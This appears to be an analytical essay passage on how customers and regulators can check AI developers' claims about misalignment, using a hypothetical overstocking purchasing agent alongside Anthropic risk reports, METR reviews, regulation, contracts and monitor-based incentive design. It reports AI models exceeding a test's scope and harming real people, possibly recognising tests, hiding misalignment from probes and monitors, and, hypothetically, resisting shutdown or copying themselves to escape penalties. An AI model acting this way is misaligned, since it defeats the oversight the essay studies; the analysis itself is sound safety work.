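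A developer that admits mistakes can still be wrong when it offers reassurances. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, goes through the failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including exposing a model's reasoning to grading pressure, training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and failing to monitor agents that had access to sensitive resources. These disclosures suggest that Anthropic reports at least some of the mistakes it finds, but they are much weaker evidence about mistakes it has not found.

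In the same risk report, Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, but it words each of the four supporting arguments more weakly. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and again based on the assessment of the current ones, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the two arguments about training.

Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. A reader can check whether they would without access to the models. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic's tests would have exposed their misalignment, and the assessment of the current models probably relies on similar tests. If a model can hide misalignment from the tests, both arguments fail. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A misaligned Claude could have written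 a favourable review just as easily, so the review is little better than an unsupported claim.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this part of the report. They worked only from the internal version, which contained examples Anthropic left out of the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. After comments from Anthropic, they clarified some wording and improved a method but changed none of their conclusions.

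Their best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report's case far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

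This doubt about the methods affects the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If the methods would produce the same reassuring report whether the risk was high or low, the ratio is one and the report should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Limited capability is a separate reason to worry less about catastrophe, but it does not help the hardware chain, because an agent that cannot cause a catastrophe may still be able to order 400 units too many.

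After seeing the withheld examples, the reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring than they would have from the public evidence alone. A customer who saw only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about it. As in Dye's model of disclosure, a reader should expect withheld evidence to be somewhat worse than published evidence, but not as bad as possible, because a developer can have innocent reasons for withholding it.

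### How summaries differ from the evidence

Other comparisons between public and private evidence support the same conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean a figure well below two.

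In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR (2026) examined the corresponding section of the company's February report, which relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and the summary of the results counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A customer who heard only that METR agreed would have wrongly taken this as support for the February report's argument.

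Preparing evidence for an outsider can also improve the developer's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during security tests, and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The first report left out the fourth incident because the search was incomplete, and the company apparently had no wish to hide it.

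Two examiners can also see the same behaviour and explain it differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two reports explain differently why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have recognised the test. These explanations have opposite implications for how the models will behave in ordinary use, and a customer who read only one report might never have learned of the disagreement.

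### One clean reading out of ten

A developer can mislead its customers without publishing a single false number. Suppose it has ten probes for overstocking. A neutral agent gets a clean result from each probe with probability 0.97, and a biased agent with probability 0.2. If the developer picks one probe in advance and publishes whatever it finds, a clean result is good evidence. But if the developer runs all ten and publishes only a clean result, a biased agent will give it something to publish with probability

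$$1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89,$$

provided that the probes' errors are independent. The table shows what such a result is worth to the chain at even odds, using the formulas for caps and noisy tests from earlier sections.

| Probes the developer ran before publishing one clean result | Chance that a biased agent yields a clean result | Chance of bias after seeing it | Best cap | Weekly value to the chain |
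|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 835 | $343 |
| 3 | 49% | 33% | 771 | $180 |
| 10 | 89% | 47% | 725 | $28 |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 718 | $3 |

The published page could look the same in all four rows. If the chain assumed that the developer had run one probe when it had run ten, the chain would set a cap of 835 units for an agent that was nearly as likely to be biased as before. On average, the chain would be about $240 a week worse off than if it had ignored the developer's results.

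Publishing all ten results would almost settle whether the agent is biased, because a biased agent has only a 3% chance of passing five or more probes, while a neutral agent would nearly always do so. This again assumes that the probes are independent. If they all shared one blind spot and always agreed, a dishonest developer would gain nothing by running more of them, and publishing every result would give readers no more evidence than publishing one.

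Researchers can select for reassuring results without bad intentions. They may treat an alarming result as a fault in the probe, repair the probe and run it again, but accept a reassuring result at once. Ten rounds of such repairs can bias the findings much as running ten probes and reporting only the most reassuring result would.

Medical researchers address this problem with *pre-registration*, which means publishing a study's plan before carrying it out. A developer could register the probe, the threshold and the test cases, and promise to publish the result either way. But it could first try ten probes in private and then register one that the agent passed. To prevent this, the developer would have to register the plan before the model's final weights existed, or let someone else choose the probe. If an auditor picked one of the ten at random, a biased agent's chance of passing would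 return to 20%.

### Charging for a false claim

Developers gain from selective reporting because an unfavourable result does them no harm. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) designs rules under which providers of bad models would rather stay out of the market. A provider pays a fee to enter and earns an amount that depends on noisy evidence about its model. The rule works if every provider of a good model can expect to earn more than the fee and no provider of a bad one can expect to recover it.

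The chain could apply this to its own purchase. Suppose it offers $10,000 for a clean result on one probe that it selects, and charges the developer $3,000 to take part. With a neutral agent, the developer expects to receive $9,700 and will accept. With a biased agent, it expects only $2,000, less than the fee, and will decline. If the developer could run ten probes and submit the best result, it would expect about $8,900 even with a biased agent, and would accept. The offer therefore distinguishes neutral agents from biased ones only if the chain chooses the probe.

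Singh and colleagues also prove that some requirements are impossible to enforce in this way. Suppose the chain requires that an agent over-order by an average of no more than 100 units a week in each of two departments, tools and paint. One model over-orders by 180 units in tools and orders correctly in paint, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. But if a developer secretly sent each order to one of the two models at random, the over-ordering would average 90 units in each department, and the developer would pass.

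Payments based on such evidence can exclude all bad providers without turning away good ones only if every random mixture of forbidden models is also forbidden. The chain could fix its rule by limiting total over-ordering across the two departments to 100 units, which no mixture of forbidden models could satisfy, but it would then also reject an honest agent that over-ordered by 60 units in each. The chain may lose less by checking which weights answer each request than by giving up good agents.

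The developer also has to know roughly what kind of agent it has, which is doubtful if the agent's preference arose by accident. A developer that sincerely trusts its biased agent will pay the fee.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most computationally demanding models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and can reach $1 million per violation.

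These penalties deter only fairly small lies. If a false statement had a 10% chance of leading to the largest penalty, the developer would expect to lose $100,000, which is very little compared with the revenue from a leading model. Damage to its reputation could be far more expensive. A tendency to order too many drills is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. The chain would have to rely on contract law and general rules against deceptive selling.

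SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so customers cannot read them, but the state will publish anonymised summaries.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on reporting. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, notify it of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, including for giving it misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or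 €15 million, whichever is higher.

A regulator that receives full reports under the threat of such fines may know a lot about a model, but the hardware chain benefits only indirectly, since most of what developers tell the AI Office stays there. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues for going further, with stricter duties to report near misses as well as incidents, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent assessments of whether companies meet them. Reports of near misses would help a customer more than the fines, because a biased agent is likely to produce many small errors before a large one.

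### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor could see what the customer cannot, and METR's access has grown quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and some other material. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, read five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and their raw reasoning. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since October 15, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

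A client can influence its auditor in many ways. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the conditions under which METR studied AI's effect on Anthropic's research. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

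In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, works in a building that also hosts employees of AI companies, and has no powers that Anthropic could not withdraw. Gyges also argues that many of the METR staff who deal with Anthropic would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. The field is small, and people with the skills to audit a leading developer have often worked for one or may want to. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR.

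METR's published criticisms suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. It found fault with Anthropic's evidence in February and again in August, and disclosed how much the company had redacted. But an arrangement that depends on one organisation's integrity might not survive a change of staff or a competitor with lower standards. If a biased agent had a 60% chance of getting past each of three auditors, independently of the others, and the developer could choose which report to publish, the developer would have a 94% chance ($1-0.4^3$) of getting a favourable one.

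Economists have tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions, and those firms routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues had auditors assigned at random to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

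Customers could create such a fund for AI. If a thousand firms like the hardware chain split the cost of a $500,000 audit, each would pay $500. Knowing its agent's bias is worth more than that to the chain in a single week, at $620. The firms would still need the developer's permission to examine the weights, and a preference that depended on one firm's instructions might require a separate reading. A law could compel access, but without one the decision rests with the developer or with bodies close to it. Anthropic, for example, has a trust with some power over its governance. According to thezvi, the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

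### Reasons for withholding evidence

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A full description of a monitoring system helps people who want to evade it, and could help a model evade it too. Research methods may be valuable to competitors. METR reports that Anthropic said it made redactions in the October study to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Test questions lose their value once they appear on the internet.

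None of these reasons requires a developer to hide how many readings it ran or how many came out badly. These counts reveal little to attackers or competitors, and they would have distinguished the rows of the earlier table. For sensitive details, METR publishes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it has the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. SB 53 similarly allows redactions for security and trade secrets. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full documents for five years.

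A developer can also make a secret test checkable later by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test cases before running them, then releasing the cases when it retires the test. Anyone can then confirm that the developer did not change them. The delay keeps the cases secret while the test is in use, but the model may have changed by the time they are public.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for publication. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying developers' claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. More evidence is needed, and publishing it has benefits that a confidential audit does not. Competitors learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. Outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress, can join the debate. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which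 makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Outsiders would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie about what it saw. They would not have to trust its judgement, though they largely had to with METR's heavily redacted October study. An investigation of OpenAI shows another limit, which is that an evaluator may confirm a problem without confirming the fix. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

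### Terms for a contract

A firm that rents an agent can ask for better evidence before it signs the contract, while the developer still wants the sale. The hardware chain should start with a claim precise enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "Under the attached instructions, this version does not aim to order more than 200 units above its own forecast." "The model is aligned" is too vague to commit the developer to anything. The contract should identify the version by a hash or a signed statement from the chip, and require the developer to report any change to that version.

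The developer should list every reading for this preference that it ran on this version, including those it considers faulty, along with the results. For each reading, it should give the recall and false positive rate, the number of known cases behind them, and whether anyone used the probe in training. The chain or its chosen auditor should pick at least one further reading from a list the developer agreed to in advance. The auditor should be free to publish its conclusions and disclose whether the developer removed anything that affected them. If the developer refuses outside access, the contract can still require it to keep complete records so that a court could examine them after a dispute.

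A warranty can be more useful than any of these documents, because the chain can check it against its own sales. Suppose the developer agrees to pay $50,000 if orders exceed later demand by an average of 200 units over twelve weeks, counting only weeks in which the cap did not limit the order. If the agent's forecasts are typically off by 150 units, a neutral agent's average error over twelve weeks will typically be about 43 units, so the developer would almost never have to pay if the agent is neutral. An agent with a bias of 400 units would almost certainly trigger the payment. Under a cap of 717 units, however, that agent would take about 38 weeks to place twelve orders that count.

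The warranty is informative even if the developer does not know what its agent wants. A developer that puts the chance of bias at 2% would charge about $1,000 for it, while one that puts the chance at 50% would charge $25,000. A worried developer would expect to lose money by offering the lower price, so a low price is better evidence than a reassuring paragraph in a system card. An agent could still order correctly until the warranty expires and then stop, so the warranty should last as long as the higher cap does.

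Many firms are too small to negotiate any of this, and standard terms usually limit what a developer will pay. A small chain could buy through an industry group or choose an open model it can have examined. If it can do neither, it should treat the developer's finding as an unsupported claim and keep the cap at 717 units.

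## Choosing the response to a verified preference

If the hardware chain gets an exact reading of every agent's bias but can respond only by setting caps, it gains just 0.0062, or about $620 a week, over the common cap. A known overstocker capped at 600 units still orders too much whenever demand is below 600. Other responses can make the same reading worth several times as much, or make it almost unnecessary.

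### Correcting the bias with a reward

One of the instruments that Bergemann and colleagues study is a reward that falls with every unit ordered. If the reading puts the bias at $\hat b$, the reward is $-2\hat b a$, and the agent chooses its order $a$ to maximise

$$-(a-\theta-b)^2-2\hat b a.$$

The agent's best order is $a=\theta+(b-\hat b)$, as if its bias were only $b-\hat b$. It still prefers full shelves, but the penalty on each extra unit now makes it stop earlier. A reading that is wrong by $e$ leaves the chain with a loss of $e^2$, so an exact reading removes the loss and an error of 100 units costs $1,000 a week.

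Without a reading, the chain could set one reward for all agents, based on the average bias of 0.2. Neutral agents would then order 200 units too few and overstockers 200 too many, for a loss of 0.04, which is the variance of the bias. (The model allows negative orders, which would mean returning stock.) Limiting orders to between 200 and 800 units would lower the loss to 0.0293. These losses are calculated from the paper's reward formula and do not appear in the paper itself.

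| Response | Weekly cost without a reading | Weekly cost with exact readings | Value of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | $4,360 | $3,730 | $620 |
| Reward | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Reward with a minimum and maximum order | $2,930 | $0 | $2,930 |

Rewards also need more accurate readings than caps do. If the chain reads an overstocker's bias as 300 units instead of 400, the mistake costs about $370 a week with a cap and $1,000 with a reward. Once the typical error exceeds about 170 units, the chain would do better to ignore the readings and use the common reward with its minimum and maximum.

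The chain must also know how much the agent cares about its orders compared with the reward. If an overstocker cares twice as much as the chain assumes, the reward removes only half of its bias. If it cares half as much as the chain assumes, it orders 400 units too few, which is as costly as the original bias. A cap works the same way however much the agent cares.

If the purchasing software subtracted 400 units from every order, an agent that noticed would add 400 units to its requests. The reward avoids this problem because it changes which order the agent wants to place.

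### Why asking the agent still fails

The chain cannot avoid reading agents' biases by letting them choose between no reward and the overstocker's reward of $-0.8a$ plus a fixed bonus. On average, a neutral agent prefers the reward with the bonus if the bonus is above 0.24, while an overstocker prefers it only if the bonus is above 0.56. Any bonus large enough to attract overstockers therefore attracts neutral agents too.

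The difference arises because an overstocker orders 400 units more than a neutral agent under either option. At 0.8 per thousand units, the charge costs it 0.32 more, so it needs a bonus larger by the same amount. Changing the bonus would not separate the types correctly, and neither would forbidding orders below zero or above 1,000 units. With those limits, a neutral agent accepts the charge for any bonus above 0.26, while an overstocker needs a bonus of about 0.54.

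This result, also calculated from the paper's formulas, covers rewards that depend only on the agent's report and its order. Such rewards cannot remove both types' bias if the chain relies on what the types say about themselves, so the chain needs to learn the bias from another source.

### Letting a biased monitor choose the reward

Bergemann and colleagues get the bias from a monitor, such as a weaker AI that reads the agent's written reasoning. They assume that the monitor knows the agent's bias exactly but does not know demand. The monitor may have a bias of its own. Suppose it would like orders to exceed demand by 100 units. Their formulas then give these weekly costs for the chain:

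| What the monitor may choose | Half of agents overstock | 5% of agents overstock |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or order a fixed 500 units | $8,000 | $800 |
| Any limits on the agent's orders | $4,530 | $690 |
| Any reward for the agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the monitor can choose any reward, it makes every agent order 100 units too many, which is what the monitor prefers. This is a large improvement if half of the agents overstock, but it does more harm than good if nearly all of them were already neutral.

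In Proposition 10, Bergemann and colleagues remove the monitor's influence by restricting its choice. The monitor picks one reward from a list that has one entry for each possible bias. Each entry applies the usual charge to orders between zero and 1,000 units and also permits two extreme orders. If the monitor's own bias is at most 100 units, the extremes could be an order of 1,600 units and a return of 600. The agent gets a bonus for choosing either extreme, and the bonus is set so that the agent chooses one only if it would otherwise want an order outside the range of zero to 1,000 units.

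Suppose the agent's bias is 400 units, but the monitor wants slightly fuller shelves and picks the reward for a bias of 300. The agent then orders 100 units too many in most weeks, as the monitor intended, but orders 1,600 when demand is above 900. This raises the monitor's own expected loss from 0.010 to 0.030, so it does better to pick the correct reward. With that reward, the agent orders exactly what the shops will sell and never places the 1,600-unit order. The chain needs only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

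The method protects the chain against the monitor's preferences but not against its mistakes. If the monitor misreads a bias of 400 as 300, the agent will still order 1,600 units in weeks of very high demand. That mistake would cost the chain about $5,130 a week, compared with $1,000 under the plain reward. A chain that doubts its monitor's accuracy should leave out the extreme orders and accept some influence from the monitor's bias.

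### Retraining the agent

For a language model, a reward is usually a score used to update the model's weights during training. A developer that applied the correction this way would change the agent's preference, intentionally or not. The developer could also try to remove the bias directly.

Retraining is most attractive when the alternatives are weak. An agent that is known to overstock and is capped at 600 units costs the chain about $7,470 a week, so a successful correction that cost $50,000 would pay for itself in seven weeks. If the chain already had a perfect reward, retraining would save nothing. Retraining also makes sense if the bias affects tasks that the chain's rules do not cover, or if many customers would benefit from one correction. It makes less sense if customers disagree about what the agent should want. A pharmacy might prefer an agent that keeps extra insulin in stock,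 and the hardware chain can restrain the same agent without changing it for the pharmacy.

Developers can sometimes use an internal reading to make the correction. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that training models to search the web gradually undid their earlier safety training, and they made more harmful searches. The researchers identified a direction in the models' activations associated with harmful searches and penalised movement along it. Within 200 training steps, the models searched as safely and answered ordinary questions as well as before.

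A model that passes the usual tests after a correction may still misbehave in particular situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it misaligned on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they asked the same questions with instructions to format the answer like computer code, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

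Mixing good and bad examples in one round of training hid more of the misalignment. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time when the coding instructions were added. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison. One of these models gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

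The chain should therefore test a corrected agent in the situations that produced the bias, such as supplier promotions. General safety scores are a poor substitute. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become misaligned in later training. Even in the right situations, a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 0.41% of the time.

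The tester also needs a different reading from the one used in training, because the agent may have learned to evade that one. Dragan and Popa describe a similar case, a Google run in which the model learned to mention fewer of its shortcuts. Until the chain has such a test, it should loosen the cap only partly. If one correction in five fails, the best cap is about 821 units, the same as for an agent that overstocks one week in five.

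### Hidden actions and unmeasured results

A principal that knows everything about an agent's type may still be unable to see what the agent does. Tian treats hidden actions as a separate problem and shows that solving the problem of unknown types does not generally solve it. In a purchasing job, the hidden action might be how carefully the agent checks suppliers' messages, since careless and careful checks often lead to the same order.

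In Tian's worked example, a principal decides how much authority to give an agent whose type it knows. Authority is worth more if the agent does more of some hidden action, such as taking care. The principal can encourage care only through its visible results, and can create only a limited incentive. For one set of values that fits Tian's assumptions, the available incentive is half of what the ideal amount of care would require, and the principal gives the agent a quarter less authority than it would if it could control the agent's care directly.

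Rewards also direct the agent towards whatever the chain measures. Sales records understate demand when a shelf runs empty, because they omit customers who left without buying. An agent rewarded for matching orders to sales would have too little reason to avoid empty shelves. It would also have no reason to care about anything missing from the records, such as damage to a supplier relationship from a rushed delivery.

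### Whether an AI agent minds a penalty

The calculations about rewards and the use of inspections to deter false claims both assume that the agent will give up some of what it wants in order to score better, but it is not clear what an AI agent would have to lose.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) sets three conditions for a real incentive. The principal must be able to set it, and the agent must be able to see it before acting. It must depend on verified results, because an agent rewarded for claiming success will always claim it. It must also change what the agent can do or what it receives. In 240 runs with two models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources, such as more computation, raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that extra resources help a model, but not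 that a model works harder to earn them. The paper's evidence about earning resources over time comes from a simulation in which the agents are built to respond to incentives.

Models sometimes respond to consequences described in a prompt, though perhaps not in the way a principal would like. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work for outcomes they preferred. But when the researchers told models that success would fund a harmful cause, judges preferred the resulting work in only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. A firm that threatens its agent with a bad outcome cannot assume that the agent will try harder.

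Legal scholars disagree about whether penalties would deter AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that liability and asset seizure will influence any competent agent that learns about them, if they affect its goals. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers this uncertain because AI agents' motives may be very different from those of people or companies. The hardware chain could at least choose a penalty that affects the known preference. An overstocker wants full shelves, so losing the right to place orders should matter to it if it considers future weeks when it acts.

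Many systems may not look ahead in this way. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and software around the model often supplies whatever continuity they have. Developers could try to give agents these preferences so that penalties would work. But an agent that cared about keeping its position might hide its defects or resist being shut down, and those are serious risks to take just to make it easier to punish.

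An agent that cared about penalties might still escape them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests penalties such as making an agent pay for its computing or closing its account when the money runs out. It also points out that a penalised agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company might close it and open another.

Penalties work more directly on systems that are still learning. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with pricing programs that learned by trial and error to keep prices high. When researchers subtracted points for prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. The penalty changed what the programs learned, so it could work without their fearing it. Such a penalty is a form of retraining, and its results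 need the same checks.

Restrictions on a finished agent can limit harm even if they deter nothing. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents edit, treats sanctions on agents without memory as containment. Slowing an agent down or suspending its privileges reduces the damage it can do, and notifying the operator alerts someone who can fix the agent. If the hardware chain is unsure whether its agent minds penalties, it should count the bad orders prevented as the only benefit of a block on orders.

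### Leaving the preference unread

Bergemann and colleagues point out that economists design incentives for people without understanding how the brain produces choices. They see research on models' internals as a complement to their approach, but much of what they propose does not require it. The case for designing incentives without that research is especially strong where the principal later finds out what the agent should have done.

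Because the chain usually learns the actual demand at the end of the week, it could give the agent a reward of $-9(a-\theta)^2$, which depends on the error in its order. An agent with bias $b$ would then order $\theta+b/10$, so an overstocker would order only 40 units too many. The average cost would be $80 a week without any reading, so even a perfect reading would be worth no more than $80 a week. This reward is far less sensitive than the charge per unit to mistakes about how much the agent cares about its own preference. If the agent cared twice as much as the chain assumed, the cost would rise to only about $260.

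This approach depends on accurate records. If the records understated demand by 100 units every week, the average cost would be about $530, because the agent would copy most of the error into its orders. A larger reward would reduce the agent's bias further but also make the agent copy more of the error.

If the agent does not respond to rewards, the chain can still estimate its bias by averaging its errors over several weeks, as under the developer's warranty. An agent that expected this might order less during those weeks, but its hidden preference would cost the chain nothing as long as the agent kept ordering correctly.

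*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues for enforceable limits more broadly, because training gives a model tendencies that can fail unnoticed, while a breach of an explicit limit is visible. The chain can check that its software rejects orders above 717 units without knowing anything about the agent's motives. Reading preferences only occasionally also gives the developer less reason to train its agents to pass a particular probe, so the probe stays more useful for those checks.

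Watching an agent's results is a poor safeguard when the first bad result is unacceptable. If the hardware chain's agent ordered too many drills for a few weeks, the chain would lose some money and learn about its agent. A hospital could not safely wait for a rare shortage to find out whether its agent would withhold a critical drug. If limits on the agent's orders would also prevent it from responding to a real shortage, the hospital would have much more reason to pay for a reading of what the agent wants.
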